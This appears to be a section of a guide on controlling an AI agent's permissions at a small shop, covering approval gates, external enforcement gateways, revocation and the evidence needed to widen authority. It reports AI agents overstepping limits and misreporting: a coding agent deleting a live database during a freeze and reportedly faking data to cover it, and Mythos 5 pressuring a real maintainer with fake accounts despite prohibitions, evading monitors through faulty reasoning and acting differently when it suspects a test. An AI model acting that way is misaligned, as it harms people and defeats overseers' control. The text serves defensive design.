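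Auto mode does much worse when the limits of a task are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in the spring on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear, and it missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Part of the reason was that file edits, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something, never reached the classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then, but these tasks resemble the shop's unresolved cases, where a good decision matters most.

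A more general objection is that the classifier may share the agent's blind spots, since both are Claude models. If the agent reads too much into a user's words, the classifier may do the same and let the action through. But a tired human does little to fix this. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%). They caught 15% of the commands it blocked. In Yan's study, a model referred all seven out-of-bounds actions to one group of participants, who approved 46% of them.

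A check by a similar model can still be useful, because models sometimes do things they can recognise as harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. DeepSeek agents always loaded the page with the decisive fact before they acted, but 39% to 87% of runs still ended in the harmful action, depending on where the fact was. When the fact was instead in an email that the task didn't require them to read, the agents almost never opened it, and over 90% of runs ended in harm. In eight of the nine runs where they did open it, they stopped in time.

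A reviewer, human or model, who sees only what the agent collected would also miss that email. The shop should therefore care more about whether the check uses evidence the agent didn't choose than about whether a person or a model does it. A classifier could check most routine work, but deletions and large refunds should still go to a person who can look things up independently. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

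### Signs that approval is failing

A very fast answer is the easiest sign to notice that a manager isn't reading requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent a median of 33 seconds on a request with full evidence, so a manager who approves a mass deletion in three seconds has almost certainly not read it. The software should start timing when the manager opens the request, not when the agent sends it. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median wait for an answer rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code spent longer in a queue, while the number of comments fell.

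If a manager almost never refuses a request, the manager may be careless, or the agent may almost never be wrong. The shop can find out by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong request that the software won't carry out even if the manager approves it. If the manager approves nine out of ten of these, m is roughly 0.9, and the shop should refuse such actions or find another approver. The shop should tell staff in advance that it runs these tests. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person.

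Standing permissions can also pile up. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, for example by letting any Python program run. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, not a lasting preference. A manager who clicks "don't ask again" during a busy sale has moved an action from hold to the permitted list, perhaps without considering whether it belongs there.

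Having few standing permissions isn't necessarily a good sign either. In Yan's study, one group of participants set their own rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that these rules sent them, and blocked fewer such actions overall than people who had set no rules.

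## Enforcing, changing and withdrawing a permission

When a manager clicks "don't ask again", the software between the agent and the shop's systems starts letting an action through. Writing "never delete customer records" in the agent's instructions doesn't change that software. The sentence becomes part of the model's input, and the model may still send a delete command.

### Instructions that did not stop an agent

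In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a programming agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. Together, these instructions amounted to weapons hold. SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway and, according to Lemkin, then made up reports and user data to cover the loss.

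*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, but according to The Stack, Replit's documentation describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. After an accident like this, the shop should ask an engineer, not the agent, what it can restore.

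Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, and one case can't show how often instructions fail. Experiments in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, give a better idea. They tested whether models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of nine of 43 runs for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

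In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model had described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary when the model was about to attack, adding up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

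From about four edits onward, most of Mythos 5's answers under separate questioning described the attack as harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The explicit prohibition worked far better than stating the facts. But with only 25 runs, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is too high for an action that could ruin a business. The shop's agent might still delete the 40,000 accounts after being told that they belong to real customers. An instruction not to delete them would probably help a lot, but the shop couldn't rely on it.

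The replays may exaggerate the problem. Companies usually put such limits in an agent's main instructions, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, and a model may give more weight to an order there than to one in a summary. A hacking exercise is also an unusual setting, because a model has some reason to treat the targets as invented.

They also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

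When Mythos 5 and two of the other models held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account, and less often the harm they might do. This is a good reason to put obstacles in an agent's way.

### Putting the check outside the model

An enforcement point is a component outside the model that lets an action through or blocks it. At the shop, it could be a small program, called a gateway, that holds the passwords for the payment service and the customer database. The agent has no passwords of its own and sends every request to the gateway. The gateway looks up the status of the action, checks the limits and any approval, and carries out or refuses the request. If Lemkin's freeze had worked this way, the database would have accepted no changes, and the deletion would have failed whatever the agent had concluded.

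Burak Oktenli argues for such a check on autonomous weapons in the June 2026 Modern War Institute article that recounts the cyberattack on thirty organisations. Oktenli mainly worries that machines act faster than people can review their actions. If a weapon acts by default while somebody nominally supervises it, anything it finishes before that person can step in has happened without authority.

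Oktenli therefore proposes that a system pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives, which the article calls failing "toward inaction". The check should happen at the point of action, perhaps anchored in hardware the system doesn't control. The authority an action needs should depend on what it could damage.

At the shop, a request to delete customer records might wait for half an hour and then expire. The gateway should also block consequential actions if it crashes, loses its rules or can't verify that an approval is genuine. For most of the agent's work, the only harm to the shop is a delay.

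But inaction can also be unsafe. A missile battery that held its fire during a fault would let an incoming missile through, and a gateway that blocked everything during a fault would also block an emergency measure against the theft of card details. The few protective actions the agent may take without asking should therefore remain available when the approval system is down.

The gateway should also ignore the agent's explanations. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file for AI coding tools, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so favoured continuing. They also report a separate incident at Anthropic in which a monitoring system would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because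 the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

Barriers outside the model can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Because a planned barrier may not be in place, the shop's engineers should regularly try forbidden actions through the agent's own connection, using a test copy of the database.

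They should also look for ways around the gateway. For example, an old administrator password in a settings file would let the agent reach the database directly. The agent can restart services, so it must not be able to restart or reconfigure the gateway.

An instruction and a gateway together are much safer than either alone, provided their failures are independent. If the agent ignored a prohibition 12% of the time and the gateway had a gap in one case out of 1,000, both would fail in about one case out of 8,300. But an agent that persists in trying to finish its task may search for the gap, and then the failures are no longer independent.

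### Keeping authority up to date

A gateway that enforces yesterday's rules may let through something that nobody would approve today. Mehdi Shajari's system, set out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, recalculates an agent's authority as circumstances change. It works in five steps:

1. The principal sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do.
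2. The system collects evidence about the agent, such as test results, and keeps only evidence that is both valid and applicable. A genuine, up-to-date test report is valid, but it is applicable only if the conditions it assumed still hold.
3. A policy turns the claims that this evidence supports into the agent's current authority, which can never exceed the ceiling.
4. When the current authority changes in any way, a version number goes up by one.
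5. Each approval carries the version number in force when the system issued it. The enforcement point rejects the approval if the number has changed since.

Let A be the ceiling, X the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E the usable evidence, C the claims it supports, and P the policy. The current authority is then

A′ = F(A, X, E, C, P), with A′ ⪯ A,

where ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect".

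Shajari illustrates this with an order to buy or sell shares. The system approves the order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number rises to 42. The enforcement point rejects the order, which needs a completely new approval. Nobody edited a policy or cancelled a password, so a system that checked only for such changes could have let the order through.

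The prototype trades through a simulated broker. In one test, the market entered a condition that the agent's earlier evaluation hadn't covered. The evaluation was still valid but no longer applicable, so the limit on a single order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost permission to trade live. In another test, the gateway stopped an order from reaching the broker because it had been approved under an old version. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly had no effect.

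People still have to choose the policy. Given the same evidence, a cautious policy in the prototype ended live trading, while a bolder one allowed it to continue with a limit of $5,000 an order.

All of these tests simulated the same kind of work. They show that the mechanism works as Shajari designed it, but not that it would prevent harm in a real company. The system can't react to a change that nobody has detected, or recall an order once a real broker has irrevocably accepted it.

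Suppose the shop has tested its agent on refunds through one payment company and then switches to another. The test results may be weak evidence of how the agent will perform with the new company's system. The gateway could lower the refund limit from £200 to £20 and raise the version number. A £150 refund approved that morning but still in the queue would then go back to a manager.

The prototype has one version number for everything the agent may do, so lowering the refund limit would also cancel an approved email. Separate version numbers for refunds, emails and the database would avoid this but would require more maintenance.

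A manager may also withdraw a single approval without changing the agent's general authority. In Shajari's example, an $8,000 order loses its compliance clearance while the agent's $10,000 limit stays in place. The design has an optional second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

### Stopping work that has already begun

Air defenders use fire control orders to start or stop a particular attack. Suppose a manager has approved a batch of 20 refunds. An AI agent has paid eight, the bank is processing two, and ten are waiting.

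| Order | What a battery does | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Attacks one designated target | Allows this batch of refunds, once |
| Cease engagement | Starts no new attack on the target, but lets missiles in flight continue | Stops the ten waiting refunds, but lets the bank finish the two in progress |
| Hold fire | Also tries to destroy missiles in flight | Also tries to cancel the two in progress |

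None of the orders recovers the eight refunds the agent has already paid. Recovering them would take a separate attempt to get the money back from customers.

An "engage" order corresponds to an approval in the hold tier. The approval should work only once, so that the agent can't reuse it for tomorrow's refunds. A manager who has spotted something odd and wants time to investigate can order "cease engagement", or "hold fire" if they already know the refunds are wrong.

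Stopping an action partway can do more harm than finishing it. If an agent has moved half of the customer records to a new database, stopping there could leave some records in neither database. A database may be able to reverse an unfinished change completely, but a sent email cannot be recalled, so engineers should decide in advance what "hold fire" means for each kind of action.

A stop order does not change the standing rules. If small refunds are on the permitted list, the agent could start another batch a minute after the manager stops one. A manager who wants no more refunds that day must also change the status of refunds to hold.

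These orders should go to the gateway, because agents sometimes ignore direct requests to stop. The shop could let any employee give a stop order but allow only managers to give an "engage" order. Anyone on duty could then press a stop button without first finding the right manager, which would make a long wait like the one on USS Gettysburg less likely.

### Handovers, expiry and lost contact

Like air defence posts, the shop's staff should acknowledge every transfer of authority, such as when the day manager goes home and an engineer takes over approvals for the night. Otherwise each may think the other is answering requests, or both may answer and disagree. The gateway should accept approvals only from the day manager until the engineer confirms the handover, and only from the engineer after that.

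The engineer should also learn what has gone wrong during the day. The new shift on the Gettysburg hadn't heard about the faulty identification equipment. A useful handover lists open requests, temporary permissions and known faults, such as a payment log that has been producing duplicates.

Temporary permissions should expire automatically. If an engineer puts the agent in the free tier for an hour to repair the checkout, the gateway should return it to its usual tier when the hour is up, even if the engineer has forgotten. This would also remove the standing permissions that people grant in a hurry and never review.

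A restriction, by contrast, should stay in force until a person lifts it. If a code freeze ended automatically at midnight, the agent could start changing the database while the engineers who had asked for the freeze were asleep.

A time limit may also run out while the agent is working. Oktenli discusses a rule for this in a second article for the Modern War Institute, from August 2026. Under US Directive 3000.09, a weapon system that can't complete an engagement within its limits of time, place and operating conditions should end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

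Suppose an engineer has approved deleting the 40,000 accounts between two and three in the morning, when the site is quiet, but by three the agent has deleted only 25,000. Under the directive's rule, the agent would stop at the next safe point and ask before continuing, even though the engineer approved the whole job. The delay may be a sign that something is wrong, and customers will soon be shopping again.

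A missile crew that loses contact with headquarters keeps working under its last status, because an attack may come before anyone restores the link. The shop's agent seldom has such a reason to carry on. If the gateway can't reach the server that stores the current statuses, it can't check whether somebody has just withdrawn a permission.

Shajari's design lets an enforcement point use a stored copy of the rules for a limited time, after which it must refuse the action or obtain a new decision. The shop might allow five minutes for refunds of up to £20. If the permission had ended in the meantime, the shop could lose at most £200, because the gateway also stores the nightly limit. The shop should not allow the gateway to rely on a stored copy for deleting records.

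### Narrowing at once and widening slowly

Oktenli's August article is mainly about what should happen after a system has lost a permission. Its example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area while it looks for a target. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its sensors, so the software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. Then the link comes back for a moment, or the sensors give one clear reading. If the software restores full permission as soon as one measure improves, an enemy can control when the weapon may fire by switching the interference on and off.

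Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A permission ends as soon as a necessary condition fails. It returns only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, independent evidence has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these. The restored permission is tied to the evidence that justified it, so a change of target or software version ends it again. Testers should attack the recovery process, for instance with intermittent interference.

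The same thing could happen at the shop without any attacker. Suppose the gateway compares the payment log with the bank's records every minute and stops refunds when the two don't match. Suppose also that a fault corrupts the log at random, so each check has a 50% chance of looking clean. If one clean check is enough to restart refunds, they will restart after two minutes on average, even though the fault is still there. If the gateway requires ten clean checks in a row, the average wait rises to about 34 hours, which gives an engineer plenty of time to notice the fault.

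Ten clean checks would give little protection against an attacker who can turn the fault off for ten minutes, so a restriction that may have a hostile cause should stay in place until a person has found out what happened.

Shajari also suggests that an agent should lose authority faster than it gains it, with a waiting period to prevent constant switching. This is untested in the prototype. When the simulated market returned to its earlier condition, the agent regained its authority, apparently without a waiting period. This is close to what Oktenli warns against.

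Oktenli raises the objection that if interference makes a weapon lose its permission to attack, an enemy can create a safe area by jamming it continuously. Oktenli replies that keeping full permission would not make the weapon any better at telling targets apart, but would only allow it to act on bad information. Designers should instead give it useful things to do while it is jammed, such as navigating, following a target or returning to a set place. It might still attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed.

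This reply is only partly convincing for weapons. A munition that keeps following a target still doesn't destroy it, so the enemy does get the safe area, at least for a while. Whether that is worse than an occasional attack on the wrong target depends on how much harm each causes. A crew choosing between weapons free and weapons tight faces the same trade-off.

The reply works much better for the shop. A fraudster who sends hundreds of suspicious claims might force the shop to suspend automatic refunds, but the agent could still read logs, answer customers from approved templates and draft refunds for a manager to send. The fraudster would have caused some delay and extra work. The shop should worry more about an intruder who triggers a restriction to disable its defences, which is another reason to keep the protective actions available.

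### How much evidence a wider permission needs

A shop that wants to move an action from hold to the permitted list needs evidence that the agent rarely gets it wrong. A run of successes is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the agent makes a mistake with probability p each time, independently, the chance of no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

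p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

300 trials without a mistake rule out only error rates above about 1%. An agent that makes a mistake in one of every 200 actions on average would still have a 22% chance of passing such a test.

The number of trials the shop needs depends on the harm an error would cause. Under the cost rule, the agent should act without asking only if its error rate is below c/H, where c is the cost of asking and H is the cost of the harm. If c is £2, this gives the following numbers.

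| Harm from a mistake | Highest acceptable error rate | Trials needed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | 10% | 30 |
| £200 | 1% | 300 |
| £50,000 | 0.004% | 75,000 |

After one mistake, the earlier trials still count as evidence, but the test has to run longer. With one mistake in 300 trials, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the shop would need about 470 trials in all to get back to 1%. The shop has to count the failure, because if it started again from zero after each mistake and waited for 300 successes in a row, even a fairly unreliable agent would eventually pass.

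The trials must also resemble the real work. Three hundred refunds from one afternoon may all depend on the same payment log, so they could be worth little more than a single trial. Handling £10 refunds well is weak evidence that an agent will handle £200 refunds well, because customers may have more reason to cheat when the refund is larger.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never delivered malicious code in the 100 simulated scenarios, but they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the error rate under test conditions, but no number of such trials can show that the agent behaves the same way elsewhere.

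The shop can partly avoid this problem by using real requests. For a few weeks, the agent drafts every refund, and a manager decides what to pay without seeing the draft. The shop then counts how often they disagree and finds out who was right. At 20 refunds a day, 300 trials would take 15 days, and the agent could do no damage in the meantime.

Collecting enough trials for a dangerous action is much harder, because the agent keeps changing. When the supplier replaces the model, the old results may no longer be applicable, in Shajari's sense, and much of the count has to start again. If that happens every three months, the shop will have about 1,800 refunds per model. Even a perfect record would then rule out only error rates above about 1 in 600, which is enough for most refunds but far from enough for mass deletions.

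The shop can use the same arithmetic to decide when a mistake should lead it to withdraw the agent's permission. At the highest acceptable error rate for mass deletions, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 actions is about 0.4%, so a single wrong deletion is strong evidence that the agent isn't good enough. For £20 refunds, the shop has accepted up to ten mistakes in 100, so one wrong refund is no reason to tighten the permission unless it points to a fault that will affect later refunds.
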